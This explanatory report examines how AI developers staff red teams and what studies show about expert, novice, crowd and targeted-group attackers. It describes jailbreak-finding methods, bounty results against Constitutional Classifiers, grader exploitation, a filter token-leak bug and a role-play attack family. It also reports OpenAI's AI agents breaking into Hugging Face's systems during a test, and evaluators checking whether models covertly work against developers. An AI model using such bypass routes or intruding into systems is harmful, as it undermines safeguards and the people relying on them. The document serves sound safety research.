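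OpenAI pays members of its red teaming network for the time they spend on a project and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can still publish their own research, and between projects they can discuss general red teaming practices and findings with one another. The company also promised to emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns, a mild form of rotation. Applications closed on 1 December 2023, though OpenAI had said in an earlier version of the invitation that it might reopen them.

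A doctor who gives the minimum of five hours a year can read some medical answers and point out the dangerous ones, but that is very little time for an adaptive attack. Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute sometimes needed five hours to find a single universal jailbreak, so a member who gives only the minimum could work all year without finding one.

Ahmad and colleagues warn that thinking like an attacker and reading harmful content can hurt red teamers, especially members of marginalised groups, and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. They also note that early access to a model may give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. Rotating places on the team more widely would spread that advantage, but it would also expose unreleased models to more people.

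### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and government institutes

In the six older exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, developers used handpicked experts, crowds or language models as red teams. Anthropic hired crowdworkers to test an early version of Claude, and they spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. For Claude 2, it brought in subject experts to examine national security risks. Such projects could last six or seven months. Anthropic has since added its bounty programme. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used language models to attack its model Gopher.

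| Team | Members | Duration | Pay | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI Red Team | Employees, plus experts on call | Permanent since 2018 | Employed by Microsoft | Generalist core with subject specialists |
| OpenAI Red Teaming Network | Outside experts | Standing pool, new selection for each project | For time spent on projects | Mainly subject specialists |
| Anthropic, early Claude | Crowdworkers | One campaign | Hourly | No specialism required |
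| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Handpicked experts | Months before release | Undisclosed | Subject specialists |
| DeepMind, Gopher | Language models | One campaign | None | Automated attacks |

Feffer and colleagues noticed that nobody had tried giving a crowd open-ended instructions and plenty of time. Crowd members would have less reason to keep attacking where success came easily, and might explore more widely. The developer would still need subject experts to assess the findings, so this approach would not be cheap.

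Governments test models too. The UK AI Security Institute has its own red team, the one Davies described. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*, the agreements let the institute study new models before and after release and suggest improvements. The UK institute had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch and shared the results with its American counterpart. Both governments therefore see models early, but this is little evidence of whether the testers are chemists, attack specialists or contractors.

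Among outside organisations, FAR.AI relied on attack specialists for its leaderboard, while SecureBio, a nonprofit, specialises in biosecurity rather than in attacks. A developer could hire both to cover the two areas.

### Embedded evaluators

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose reports one investigator described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

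In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Embedded evaluators work for another organisation but spend weeks or months inside the developer. Later that month, executives of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

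These evaluators mainly study whether a model might act against its developer's intentions, and whether the developer would notice. Most are not looking for jailbreaks, but their arrival matters for red teaming because it has forced developers to state publicly whom they will admit, for how long and on what terms.

Anthropic admitted six METR employees as outside evaluators in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest, which now includes SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those in the higher two don't need permission,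 although Anthropic may require some redactions.

In November, OpenAI named four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine. Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will work at OpenAI for four months, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If all six work full time, that comes to about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 for the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, announced a six-week stay in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

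| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Reuters |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Reuters |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Reuters |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | ITPro |
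| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | ITPro |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Transluce |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | ITPro |

Both companies have matched organisations to subjects, much as OpenAI matches individual experts to domains. Only Faculty's task is described as general adversarial testing, although Apollo will also check whether red teaming can provoke a model into undermining its developers. A new way to bypass the filters on chemical weapons could easily fall outside all seven assignments.

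### Who chooses the testers

Developers choose almost everyone who tests their models, including the evaluators who are supposed to be independent. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI often approves each member of an assessment team and decides which employees the team may talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

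Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reports. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

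Financial ties raise a similar concern. Accenture, whose subsidiary Faculty is to work as an embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's evaluators must not own shares in the developer or receive funding from it, a condition Accenture would not meet. Nonprofits could cover their own costs, but they would need funders, and CNBC found no settled answer as to who those would be.

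In reply, OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and disputes. Anthropic replies that it cannot veto METR's findings and can demand only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public. The blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of organisations but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

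Feffer and colleagues suspect that internal teams may never recommend drastic measures such as blocking a release, because their employer wants to sell the product. External teams may be more willing to recommend such measures but usually have no power to enforce them. All six exercises they compared found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. This is consistent with their suspicion, but the developers may instead have fixed the worst problems before release.

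The choice of testers matters most when a red team finds few or no jailbreaks. Defenders can confirm a working jailbreak by running it again, no matter who found it or who paid them. A failure to find one is good evidence that the model is hard to jailbreak only if the testers were skilled and had enough time. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could hire unskilled testers, or hire skilled ones for only a few days, and truthfully announce that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak.

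### What developers disclose

Readers could judge such an announcement if they knew who the testers were and how long they had worked, but developers seldom disclose both. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, only half of the developers published examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic released the most, a dataset of 38,961 attacks by its crowdworkers. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they paid experts, and none gave the complete cost.

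Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Criminals can use a published jailbreak before defenders have fixed the weakness, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict control of such information. OpenAI also wants outside assessors to give it time to fix what they find before they publish, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Developers also worry about trade secrets, and an evaluator may need the details a company most wants to protect in order to explain a risk. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that this had led to disputes and redactions.

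Cost limits what organisations can do. Ahmad and colleagues say their kind of red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and doubt that smaller organisations can afford it on a large scale. Feffer and colleagues see this as a reason to publish what red teaming costs, since outside groups need that information to plan a similar exercise.

None of these reasons justifies silence about a team's make-up, because knowing the number of testers, their fields and their hours would not help anyone attack a model. Ahmad and colleagues themselves include testers' backgrounds among the things a developer might disclose, and OpenAI has published some details of its red teaming in the reports that accompany its models. Feffer and colleagues would also ask how the organisers selected members, how many came from outside, what blind spots the group might have and what incentives its members had. The hours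 matter most for comparing teams, because outsiders cannot calculate a discovery rate without them.

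## Experiments that compare different kinds of attackers

A few experiments have given different kinds of attackers the same target and task, a comparison that developers' accounts of red teaming don't make. They compared experienced attackers with inexperienced ones, an expert with a program that chose at random, and members of a group that a model might insult with people outside it. The experiments tested individuals, not whole teams.

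### Novices and experts

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people to jailbreak GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. Participants first rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers classed those who chose 5 or less as novices and the rest as experts, and balanced the sample between the two. Half of each could use ChatGPT to help write their attacks, while the others had to work without any language model, making four groups of 23.

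Every participant tried to get GPT-3.5 to give as much detail as possible in response to the same request for a believable fake news story. Yu and colleagues explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Participants worked alone, made as many attempts as they liked, and received a $15 gift card. Annotators scored each of the model's answers from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed reply. The researchers then calculated each participant's highest and total scores.

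The experts did better on both measures. They reached scores of 2 or 3 more often, while some novices got only refusals. The size of the experts' advantage is hard to judge because Yu and colleagues plot the scores without giving a success rate for each group or a correlation between self-rating and score. Yu and colleagues put more weight on the fact that many novices also succeeded.

The participants' first moves explain part of the gap. Thirty-nine of the 46 novices and 11 of the 46 experts began by typing in the forbidden request unchanged, which failed every time. Twenty-one novices then tried small changes, which also failed. Most experts adapted jailbreaks already in circulation, often reusing the same keywords.

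The experts' head start therefore came largely from knowing what other people had posted. That knowledge is worth less to defenders who already keep a collection of public jailbreaks. Developers also tend to block the exact wording of popular jailbreaks, so FAR.AI adapted public techniques for its leaderboard instead of copying them.

The novices may have been more useful for finding new kinds of attack. According to Yu and colleagues, their attacks were more varied than the experts', possibly because published examples had influenced them less. The researchers had sorted 448 public jailbreaks into ten patterns, and some novices came up with a version of a known technique that was not among those patterns. Everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer. This is weak evidence that novices find different jailbreak families, because the researchers read the attacks and described their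 variety but did not count the families each group found.

Help from ChatGPT made no clear difference to participants' highest scores. The gap between people with and without it had a p-value of 0.12, meaning a gap at least that large would occur about 12 per cent of the time if the help had no effect. The test pooled novices and experts, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT helps novices catch up. GPT-3.5 was also easy to jailbreak, so an assistant could add little. When Yu and colleagues later had a program rewrite 766 of the participants' failed attempts, it turned 729 into successes.

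Participants decided when to stop, so the experts may have scored higher partly because they tried for longer than the other group. Both measures tend to rise with the number of attempts. Yu and colleagues treat a high total as a sign that someone succeeded in several ways, but nobody removed the duplicates, so the total may come from one trick used repeatedly.

The label "expert" should also be treated with caution, because few participants rated themselves 8 or above. Most of the experts had picked 6 or 7 on a scale that each person interpreted for themselves. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attackers might behave differently or have better strategies. The results provide little evidence about full-time attack specialists such as those on Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute.

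These experiments also provide little evidence about today's best-defended models. Davies's specialists look for universal jailbreaks, whereas Yu and colleagues' participants needed only one answer to a fairly mild request. A novice who can get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5 in an afternoon might make no progress on a current model's safeguards against biological weapons. The gap between novices and specialists is probably much wider on such a target.

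### An expert against random search

FAR.AI's comparison from the summer of 2026 uses current models and much more skilled human input. Timm and colleagues compared 500 combinations of known techniques chosen by an experienced red teamer with 1,000 random ones. They started both sets from the same 23 core techniques, which carry the harmful request, and spread the combinations roughly evenly across them. A program then added other techniques at random, while the red teamer added those that tend to work in practice.

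FAR.AI tested the candidates in stages to save money. In each of five subjects, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks, a candidate first had to work on half of a set of eight requests, and then on half of another 24. FAR.AI tested the candidates that passed both stages on all 72 requests for that subject. It counted a candidate as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the requests in at least one subject.

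| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's advantage is larger than the difference in counts, because the expert had half as many candidates. Per candidate, the expert found about 12 times as many universal jailbreaks as the program did for Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as many for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker choosing at random would need to test 56 candidates on average to find a universal jailbreak for Gemini, while two or three of the expert's candidates would usually be enough.

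The expert's jailbreaks also worked more widely. Most of the random jailbreaks were universal in only one subject, while many more of the expert's worked in three or more, even though the expert had not tuned them to any particular model or subject.

Much of the expert's skill lay in avoiding techniques that didn't help. Timm and colleagues used the random trials to estimate how much each technique raised or lowered the success rate. The five techniques that the expert favoured most relative to the program all raised it. Five that the program used and the expert avoided had little effect or lowered it. A program could use the same trials to learn to avoid some of the unhelpful techniques, so part of the expert's advantage might not last.

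Timm and colleagues base their conclusion that the expert found no new kinds of weakness on a rank correlation. They used five subjects each for Grok and Gemini, which gave ten pairs of model and subject. They ranked the pairs by the average success rate of the random candidates, ranked them again using the expert's candidates, and compared the two orderings. The correlation was 0.93, on a scale where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones, so the expert did best almost exactly where the program did best.

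That supports a narrower conclusion than the one Timm and colleagues draw. The correlation shows that the expert and the program succeeded against the same models in the same subjects, but they could have exploited different gaps in the safeguards. The expert also could not invent a new technique, because both sets of candidates came from the same list of 67. To learn whether experts find new jailbreak families, FAR.AI would have to let them work without the list and then compare the weaknesses behind their jailbreaks with those the program found.

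Neither method broke the two most robust models, so those results can't be used to judge the value of expertise. If the expert's candidates are typical of what that person would write, 500 failures in a row suggest that fewer than about 0.6 per cent of further candidates would work. Adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI did not test, might still succeed, because they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They also depend on a skill that attack specialists are supposed to have.

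For staffing, the main limitation is that the expert was compared with random search, which picks techniques blindly, rather than with generalists. A generalist who has tested chatbots for a few months has some idea which techniques work, so the expert's advantage over a generalist is probably smaller than 12-fold or 26-fold, though how much smaller is unknown. One person wrote all 500 expert candidates, and another expert might have done much better or worse. The comparison also counts candidates rather than hours, so it doesn't show how much the expert found per hour.

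### Attackers from the targeted group

Expertise can also come from experience outside work. Someone who has heard insults about their own ethnic group for years may know better than an outsider how to provoke a model into repeating them, and may recognise a veiled insult that others miss. These are separate abilities, and a red team might need only one.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both in *STAR* (2024). They recruited 225 red teamers in the United States, who held 8,360 conversations with one model in January 2024 and spent 1,614 hours in total, or about 12 minutes per conversation. For each conversation, the red teamer received instructions, assembled from a template, that specified which rule to make the model break and how aggressively to try. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group defined by race, gender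 or both.

Weidinger and colleagues assigned half of the attacks on each group to members of that group and half to outsiders. Normally, two other people from the targeted group then judged whether the model had broken the rule. If their ratings were far apart, a third read their reasons and gave another rating. All the attackers had the same target, the same kind of instructions and the same kind of judge, which makes this the best-controlled comparison of human attackers described here.

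Members of the targeted group were no better than outsiders at getting the model to break the assigned rule. They succeeded in 26 per cent of conversations, and outsiders in 29 per cent. When the researchers counted a break of any rule, members succeeded in 41 per cent and outsiders in 35 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

These results don't show that the two kinds of attacker are equally good, because a modest advantage in either direction could have gone undetected. Ranges calculated from the p-values of 0.30 and 0.10 run from members being roughly 3 points better to 9 points worse at breaking the assigned rule, and from about 13 points better to 1 point worse at breaking any rule.

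The template may also have narrowed the gap. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that such detailed instructions may make it harder for specialised experts to use their knowledge. Their red teamers could choose the topic and wording, but not which group or kind of harm to focus on.

Group membership had a clearer effect on how people judged the conversations. Weidinger and colleagues also asked outsiders to judge some of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45 per cent of cases. The outsiders' figure is 30 per cent in the paper's text but 38 or 39 per cent in its tables, which makes the gap much smaller. Most of the difference came from hate speech, where the figures were 50 per cent for members and 41 per cent for outsiders. For stereotypes they were 44 and 41 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to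 chance.

Judges from the targeted group also objected more often to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, such as the idea that everyone in a group is good at the same thing. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model didn't challenge a user's offensive remark. They were also more inclined to excuse an answer because it contained a disclaimer. On this evidence, a red team with only a few members of the targeted group would do better to have them judge answers than write attacks.

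The experiment measured how often the two kinds of attacker succeeded, but not whether they found different weaknesses. Weidinger and colleagues compared the topics of the STAR conversations with those in two earlier exercises. About 42 per cent of the STAR conversations they sampled fell into two clusters about gender and racial bias, compared with 6 per cent of those written by Anthropic's crowdworkers. But the STAR instructions often specified these topics, and STAR and the Anthropic exercise had different targets, so the difference is not evidence that the kind of attacker mattered.

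### What the work costs participants

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, looked more closely at how people are affected by trying to make a model express prejudice against their own group. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. After a short training session, each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, most often ChatGPT, to produce that stereotype. They could consult a card of suggested approaches.

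The participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 of them as successes, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures. Many struggled until their first success, then improved quickly. They drew on their own experiences and fears, such as the remarks a parent might make after interviewing a tutor. Several believed that an outsider would not have thought of the right follow-up questions.

They may be right, but Kim and colleagues had no outsiders attempt the same task, so the study cannot show that people who face a stereotype find more failures, or different ones. The participants also judged their own results. Those more sensitive to bias reported more successes, either because they wrote better attacks or because they counted more answers as harmful. The harm they identified most often, 35 times, was an unstated assumption that people from regional universities are inferior. An outsider might well overlook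 that, as the judges in STAR sometimes overlooked indirect references, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

Kim and colleagues did measure how the task affected the participants, using questionnaires before and after it. Distress and negative emotions both rose, and the effects were large by the usual statistical standard. Participants became more conscious of the stigma attached to their universities and thought less well of their group's standing. Their individual self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heart, and others felt ashamed or began to doubt their own futures.

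Participants could find a successful attack more upsetting than a failed one. One felt proud of completing an attack but sad about what the model had written, while another found a refusal reassuring and agreed with the model's reasons for it. Failed attacks could also be distressing. One participant, whose attacks all failed, had repeatedly drawn on painful experiences to try to make the model call people like him inferior, and felt ashamed of doing so. Others said the work gave them a sense of purpose, and 14 of the 20 participants would have liked more time.

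Anyone red teaming on this subject might find it upsetting, and Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so they cannot tell how much of the distress came from being the target. Their screening probably made the effect look smaller than it would be in an ordinary red team. They excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, had researchers trained in counselling psychology monitor the sessions, and offered a meditation break and free counselling. Participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours. A developer that recruits people for their experience of discrimination would need to budget for similar care, and for shorter shifts than it might give an attack specialist testing filters against computer viruses.

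### Subject specialists and lay testers

None of the studies described here compares chemists, doctors or other subject specialists with lay testers on the same model. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which medical professionals who joined the red teaming of healthcare systems found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. This is evidence that medical professionals find different risks, but adding them to a team also adds people and hours, so a fair test would give the technical team the same amount of extra help.

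STAR used medical professionals and fact-checkers to judge conversations in their fields because Weidinger and colleagues expected specialists to give more reliable verdicts. Their experiment compared judges only by group membership, so it does not show how many dangerous medical answers an ordinary annotator would have passed as safe.

Specialists don't always agree. For half of its harmful requests, FAR.AI had two subject experts rate whether each request made scientific sense and whether it was clearly meant for harm. The experts largely agreed on biology, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. They agreed less on chemistry and explosives, where the same material or procedure often has a legitimate use in industry or teaching. If a red team relies on one chemist to decide which answers are dangerous, some of its findings may depend on which chemist it hired.

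An experiment on whether subject knowledge helps testers attack a model would need to separate attacking from judging. Chemists and lay testers could attack the same model for the same number of hours, and a separate panel of chemists could then grade the answers without knowing who obtained them. If the chemists got more dangerous answers, their knowledge would have helped them attack. If the two groups did equally well but the lay testers had dismissed half of their successes as harmless, the developer could keep its lay testers and hire a chemist to read the transcripts.

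### From individuals to whole teams

None of these studies randomly assigned whole teams to specialist, generalist and rotating structures. Yu and colleagues' participants could not talk to one another, and FAR.AI's expert worked from a list. The results therefore do not show whether specialists learn from each other, get in each other's way or keep finding the same jailbreaks. The studies of people were also too short to test rotation, which should matter only once attackers have had time to run out of ideas.

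Their results are also hard to combine because the attacks were judged differently. Yu and colleagues used human annotators, FAR.AI used a program, STAR mostly used members of the targeted group, and Kim and colleagues' participants graded themselves. Wan and colleagues found that the choice of judge can change which of two models looks safer, and it could also change which of two kinds of attacker looks more successful. Instructions varied too, from no examples to detailed templates. This matters because Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that changing only an automated attacker's instructions changed its success rate.

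Experimenters cannot assign expertise at random, so in any comparison, experts may also differ from novices in persistence, age or free time. But experimenters can recruit a pool of experts and generalists and then decide at random who works with whom, and which teams change members halfway through. Differences in results between the team structures would then be due to the structures or to chance.

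Such an experiment would take many hours of attacks because each team, however many members it has, provides only one result. The earlier model of a team, whose numbers are invented, allows a rough estimate. With 20 hours of attacks per team, three specialists in different jailbreak families found 2.31 families on average, while two generalists found 1.90. Because individual teams would vary a good deal around those averages, an experimenter would need about 57 teams of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That comes to nearly 2,300 hours of attacks, compared with the 1,614 hours that STAR's red teamers worked.

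Detecting larger differences takes far fewer teams. Two specialists in the same family found only 1.34 families in the model, so fewer than ten teams of each kind should be enough to distinguish them from specialists with different skills. A developer with a few hundred hours could start by testing whether it matters that its best attackers all know the same techniques.

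## Results from bounty programmes, competitions and expert teams

Developers have paid for far more hours of attacks than any experimenter has. Three of Anthropic's exercises alone total an estimated 10,000 hours, over four times what the experiment on whole teams would need. However, nobody assigned teams to targets at random in these exercises, so the results also reflect differences in time, access and target.

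### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

Anthropic recruited the red team for its early models mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 people in the United States wrote 38,961 attacks. They chose a topic and tried to make a model behave badly in conversations that usually lasted one to four turns. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations.

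After each conversation, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, they succeeded about 35 per cent of the time, but others often disagreed. Three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure.

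About 50 people wrote roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Ganguli and colleagues also estimated each worker's effectiveness from an automated score of how harmful the model's replies were. Some workers were particularly effective, but those who wrote the most attacks were not necessarily the best. Pay per task rewards speed, and some workers reused a single fill-in-the-blank request, changing only a word or two each time.

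Ganguli and colleagues doubted that the crowd could judge its own results in technical areas. Some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or illegal drugs, but it was unclear whether they knew enough chemistry to tell a usable answer from an invented one. Ganguli and colleagues also saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs, although the models had been trained partly on computer code. Anthropic staff who tested the models informally found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowd's data, including one based on role-play.

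The staff had an advantage because they found the role-play attacks on a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, and the attacks exploited that helpfulness. The crowd aimed only about a fifth of its attacks at models of this type, because Anthropic assigned nearly half of the work to a different type. Still, the crowd made almost 8,000 attempts on these models and missed a family of jailbreaks that the staff noticed. The staff's informal testing left no record of hours, so this example can't show whether they found jailbreaks at a higher rate.

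### A bounty that found no universal jailbreak

Anthropic selected the participants for its later bounty programme, which targeted Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers. These are filters that Anthropic trains on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, scored most applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics, and the highest scorers got in. Only about 183 of the 405 took a serious part, which meant sending at least 15 messages and triggering the filters at least three times.

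Over two months, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the system, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic paid $95,000, but nobody found a universal jailbreak. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten test questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gave. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unprotected model's, no report answered more than five questions. The best participant reached six by combining several reports.

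This crowd spent an estimated 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the 3/T rule, the 95 per cent upper bound on its discovery rate is about 0.64 per 1,000 hours, or one every 1,570 hours. The bound would be 0.93 per 1,000 hours at the bottom of the interval for total effort and 0.40 at the top. The 183 people averaged about 26 hours each, so the result is weak evidence of what one capable person could do with several months.

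Most of the people invited had experience of jailbreaking, and some described themselves as full-time bounty hunters. Others were hobbyists or newcomers. Sharma and colleagues chart participants' experience and success separately, so readers cannot tell whether the professionals got further than the beginners. Every participant had the same target, questions and grading, so breaking the results down by experience could provide a much larger version of Yu and colleagues' comparison of novices and experts.

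The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Blocking more requests can make a system harder to jailbreak but less useful to customers. The bound of 0.64 therefore applies to a system that refused too many ordinary requests for Anthropic to sell.

One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter had flagged an answer. They excluded the report because the filter itself had worked. The exclusion makes sense in a test of filters, but a real attacker could have exploited the error, and a red team hired to test a whole product should get credit for finding it.

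The most successful reports mainly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question so mildly that the answer no longer helped much with the original task, while others obtained very long answers that scored points by touching on many topics. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers target the weakest part of a system, which in this case was the evaluation. When a developer ties a large prize to a scoring formula, some participants will try to exploit the formula. A subject specialist who read the transcripts could have distinguished many of these answers from useful ones.

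The programmer Simon Willison objected to the goal itself because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that such a jailbreak would rarely get an attacker through a long technical process. If the process has ten independent steps and the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten answers is only 0.6 per cent. But an attacker may need help with only two or three steps and find the rest in a library.

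Willison's objection becomes stronger when the crowd's results are pooled. Four reports met the half-detail threshold on the hardest question, and more than 30 did on the easiest, so participants had together got past the filters on every question, at least according to the automated grader. They were competing for money and had little reason to combine their methods, but a criminal group would be free to do so.

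### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a system protected by Constitutional Classifiers for a week. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Participants had to clear eight levels in order, getting a detailed answer to one question about chemical weapons at each level. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak, and it called another jailbreak borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

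The two results are compatible with equally able crowds attacking equally strong filters, even though only the open crowd found a universal jailbreak. It found one in 3,700 hours, a rate of 0.27 per 1,000 hours, which is well below the upper bound from the first bounty. A crowd finding universal jailbreaks at that rate would find none in 4,720 hours about 28 per cent of the time.

The targets probably differed. The demonstration had fewer questions, all on one subject. Anthropic had also reworked the classifiers to refuse far fewer ordinary requests, and if the demonstration used the newer version, participants may have had an easier target. Participants could check each answer with an automated grader, which no real attacker would have, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, staff could have investigated accounts that kept triggering the classifiers.

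### Later versions of the classifiers

Anthropic continued to run bounties as it redesigned the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives results for four versions, beginning with a rebuilt form of the earlier design. A high-risk vulnerability is still one that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, and a universal jailbreak is one that gets answers to all eight.

| Version | Attack messages | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
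|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The number of high-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 messages fell from 0.019 for the first version to 0.005 for the last. The newer filters may well be better, but the counts from these bounties are too small to establish by how much. If the production version were as weak as the rebuilt design, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 messages, and would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time.

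Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found no universal jailbreak, so the 3/T bound is about 1.7 per 1,000 hours. This bound is weaker than the 0.64 from the first bounty because participants worked for less time. But the production version refused only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, so the bound applies to a system that people can use.

The closest comparison between a crowd and experts on the same target comes from tests of the two-stage filter. Bounty hunters, offered a top prize of $35,000, sent 569,000 messages and found no universal jailbreak. Expert red teamers outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic does not name these experts, although it thanks the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and FAR.AI for testing various versions.

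The bounty results alone would have justified too much confidence in the two-stage filter. The experts' success is hard to attribute to an easier target, unless they attacked different questions. It could still be due to their tools or how long they worked, neither of which Anthropic describes in detail. Bounty hunters who had the same tools and were paid a salary might have done as well.

### The same workers against three targets

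OpenAI instead kept the workforce the same and changed the target. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, to obey its most trusted instructions when less trusted ones conflict with them. For example, if a chatbot's operator tells it to keep a PIN secret, it should not let a user talk it into revealing the number. The researchers compared the original model, the retrained model, and the retrained model with a monitor that checked each reply.

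Researchers recruited 127 remote workers in the United States, whose education ranged from high school diplomas to doctorates. Each worker attacked ten combinations of a target and a type of task, revising their attacks as they went. A program checked whether the model had broken the rule, which avoids most disputes about what counts as harm.

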